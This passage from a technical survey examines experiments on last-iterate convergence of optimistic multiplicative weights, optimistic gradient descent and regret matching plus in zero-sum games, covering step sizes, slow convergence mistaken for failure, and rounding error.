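A step size of 11 is less extreme than it seems because the rescaling leaves payoffs of at most about 0.15. At this scale, the theorem's limit of 1/8 for payoffs up to 1 becomes about 0.8. The variance formula comes much closer to the observed breaking point. Random games of this size typically have equilibria that use about half of the actions. If both players play 16 actions with equal probability, the largest frequency is about 0.044, and the local stability threshold of Hadiji and Sachs is η ≈ 13. Uneven probabilities would probably lower the threshold somewhat.

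The same estimate shows why each method needs its own step size. With the same small step size, OMWU would need about 256 times as many iterations as OGDA to get ten times closer to the equilibrium. If each method used its best step size and the equilibrium probabilities were evenly spread, the two would be about equally fast near the equilibrium, so the lead that OGDA keeps after tuning presumably comes from uneven probabilities.

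We learn little about the worst case from one random matrix, because the hard games in the lower bounds have parameters chosen according to the length of the run. Experiments can still show behavior that has not been proved. Wei and colleagues saw OMWU converge exponentially on a five-action game. The linear-rate theorems for OMWU do not cover that game, because the first player's only equilibrium strategy leaves two actions unused.

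### Telling exponential from slower convergence

To test curved strategy sets, Wei and colleagues ran OGDA on the payoff x₂y₁ − x₁y₂. Each player chose a pair (a, b) with a between 0 and 1/2 and b between aⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 2, 4, 6 and 8. The equilibrium is at (0, 0) for both players, where the boundary is curved. They plotted the distance to equilibrium on log-log axes, where a power of t appears as a straight line. All four runs converged more slowly than exponentially. For n = 2, this agrees with their proof that the distance cannot fall faster than 1/t.

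A short run may not distinguish 1/t convergence from exponential convergence. An error of 1/t halves between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and so does an exponential error that halves every thousand steps. By step 10,000, the 1/t error has fallen tenfold since step 1,000, while the exponential error has fallen 512-fold.

In another experiment, each player mixed two actions and the payoff was x₁² − y₁² + 2x₁y₁. OGDA converged exponentially and outperformed OMWU. In 2021, Lei and colleagues reported a different result for this game, which Wei and colleagues suspect came from another version of OGDA. The update rules support the newer result. At equilibrium, both players give their first action zero probability, but the incentive to abandon it shrinks as its probability falls. OMWU therefore reduces that probability only at a rate of about 1/t, while OGDA reduces it by a roughly fixed fraction per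 step.

### Two ways to misread a flat curve

A flat error curve may come just before rapid convergence. Take the earlier game with payoffs 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. Suppose that the second player already chooses the second column almost always, but the first player starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the better row. With η = 0.1, OMWU gives:

| Step | Duality gap | KL divergence |
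|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 13.8 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 3.8 |
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

OMWU increases the logarithm of the better row's probability by a nearly constant amount per step, so the KL divergence, which depends on that logarithm, falls steadily from the start. Someone who plotted only the gap and stopped at step 50 might still conclude that the method had failed.

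In the hard two-action games of Cai and colleagues, a small gap can be mistaken for closeness to equilibrium, because OMWU's gap stays small for a long stretch before it rises again. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the KL divergence stays between about 0.6 and 0.65 over the first 5,100 steps, so play has hardly approached the equilibrium.

Cai and colleagues simulated this game with OMWU, the log-barrier and squared Euclidean versions of the same method, and OGDA, and plotted the path and the gap. OGDA spiralled in, while the other three kept overshooting in slowly shrinking loops, which made the gap rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. They then ran OMWU with three values of δ at η = 0.1, and the flat stage grew in proportion to 1/δ, consistent with their proof.

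They also tried step sizes that shrink as a player's past losses accumulate. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives a step size of about 1.4/√t, or 0.014 by step 10,000. OMWU went through smaller loops but took more steps to complete each one. This supports their conjecture that decreasing step sizes do not remove the problem, though testing one value of δ cannot show how the delay grows as δ shrinks.

Rounding error can make OMWU appear to converge to a wrong strategy. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, OMWU brought the first player's probability of the first row within e⁻⁵⁰ of one, so they used 1,000 digits of precision. Double-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly one. A program that then computes the other probability by subtraction gets zero, and OMWU's multiplicative updates keep it at zero. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this error without extra digits.

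### Changing the equilibrium and the starting point together

The paired 1,500-step runs of OMWU by Lazarsfeld and colleagues come closest to a direct test of how equilibrium variance affects speed. With η = 0.2 in both runs, progress is much slower when the equilibrium is at (0.9, 0.1) than when it is at (0.5, 0.5). But the runs also differ in their starting points, with both players initially playing their first action with probability 0.5 in the slower run and 0.25 in the other.

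The comparison is therefore not fully controlled. The initial KL divergence is about 0.29 in the balanced game and 0.74 in the lopsided one, but the balanced game's head start is too small to explain the result. If the payoff interaction D is 2, the balanced game makes up that difference in about 90 steps once play is near the equilibrium.

The size of the payoffs matters more. The earlier estimates, that 1,500 steps shrink the distance about 2,000-fold in the balanced game and less than threefold in the lopsided one, assumed D = 2. For D = 1, as in the standard matrix that Lazarsfeld and colleagues use in their proofs, the factors are about 6.5 and 1.3. Someone who saw only the lopsided run at this scale could easily mistake slow convergence for no convergence. A cleaner test would keep D and the initial KL divergence the same and vary only the equilibrium.

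These runs also fall outside the rate theorem they illustrate. That theorem, from the same paper, requires a step size below 1/36 in every game, and the runs use 0.2, which is more than seven times that. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the runs do satisfy the global step-size condition of Hadiji and Sachs, which gives convergence but no rate.

### Unequal steps and the limits of a 10,000-step run

Hadiji and Sachs ran OMWU on matching pennies with many pairs of step sizes and counted a run as convergent if it came within a small distance of the equilibrium in 10,000 steps. The results depended on the product η_xη_y, in line with their theory. Some runs converged with products above the proven global limit.

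Some runs with products below 0.01 also failed the test, although the theorem guarantees that they converge. The authors attribute this to the cut-off, and their explanation is consistent with the local formula. With a product of 0.001, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 4,600 steps, so 10,000 steps shrink it only about 150-fold. With a product of 0.0001, 10,000 steps shrink it by a factor of less than 1.7.

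The result for a variant of matching pennies that is not zero-sum is harder to interpret. Hadiji and Sachs kept the product just below the stability threshold and varied the ratio η_y/η_x from 1 to 120. They set the strength of the optimistic correction to m ≈ 0.81, which allows the largest product. The second player always started at (1/4, 3/4), while the first player's start ranged over a grid. When the ratio was large, fewer starting points had led close to the equilibrium after 10,000 steps.

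The experiments don't show whether those runs were slow or would never have converged. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium depend only on the product, so the long-run local speed is the same for every ratio. The difference must therefore come from how play approaches the equilibrium, or from starting points that never lead there.

Unequal step sizes can help when the players' payoffs have different scales. In one experiment, Hadiji and Sachs multiplied one player's matching-pennies payoffs by 10 and divided the other's by 10. After 1,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, a step-size ratio of 100 gave better results than ratios of 1 or 0.1. If the first player has the larger payoffs, a ratio of 100 cancels the mismatch exactly, which would explain the result. However, the paper's definition of the game gives the larger payoffs to the second player. A ratio of 100 would then increase the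 mismatch from 100 to 10,000, so the definition is probably reversed.

The most surprising experiment used a zero-sum version of rock–paper–scissors with payoffs as large as 10 and equilibrium strategies (1, 10, 10)/21 and (1, 1, 10)/12. It again used m ≈ 0.81, with equal step sizes 1 percent below the local stability limit. From some starting points, play stayed at least 0.2 away from the equilibrium throughout the second half of a 10,000-step run. An equilibrium that attracts nearby play may therefore not attract play from every starting point, although numerical error remains a possible explanation.

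The steps in this run were extremely long, with the formula giving η ≈ 0.86. The global guarantee for ordinary OMWU, with m = 1, holds only up to about 0.04. At η = 0.86, a payoff difference of 10 changes the odds between two actions more than 5,000-fold in one step. The experiment raises doubts about relying on local stability with long steps, but it does not contradict the guarantee for ordinary OMWU.

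### Regret matching plus

Experiments exposed a problem with the last iterate of regret matching plus when there was still little theory about it. Poker programs that use this algorithm normally rely on the average strategy. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, tested the current strategies on a game with three actions per player. Regret matching plus failed to converge in their runs, whether the players moved simultaneously or in turn. A predictive version, which uses the latest regrets as a forecast of the next ones, also failed to converge when the players moved simultaneously.

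If play keeps cycling in a finite run, we cannot tell whether the cycle is permanent or play is converging very slowly. OMWU also makes large loops in the hard two-action game, but it still converges. A calculation for matching pennies gives stronger evidence against the convergence of simultaneous regret matching plus. If each player's accumulated regrets add up to 20 and play is close to (1/2, 1/2), the next update is approximately a plain gradient step with ησ = 0.1, which increases the distance from equilibrium by about half a percent.

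Resetting negative totals to zero does not prevent this, because both actions have positive totals near the equilibrium. Forgetting old losses removes the overshoot that makes OMWU get stuck, but it does not move the iterates toward the equilibrium the way an optimistic correction does.

The predictive version includes a correction, so it fails for another reason. Its strategy depends on the proportions of the accumulated regrets. When these regrets are small, a slight change in them can alter the strategy sharply, and the opponent's last move becomes a poor forecast of the next. Cai, Farina and colleagues proved that a smoothed version, which keeps the regrets away from zero, converges in the last iterate, and at a linear rate with restarts.
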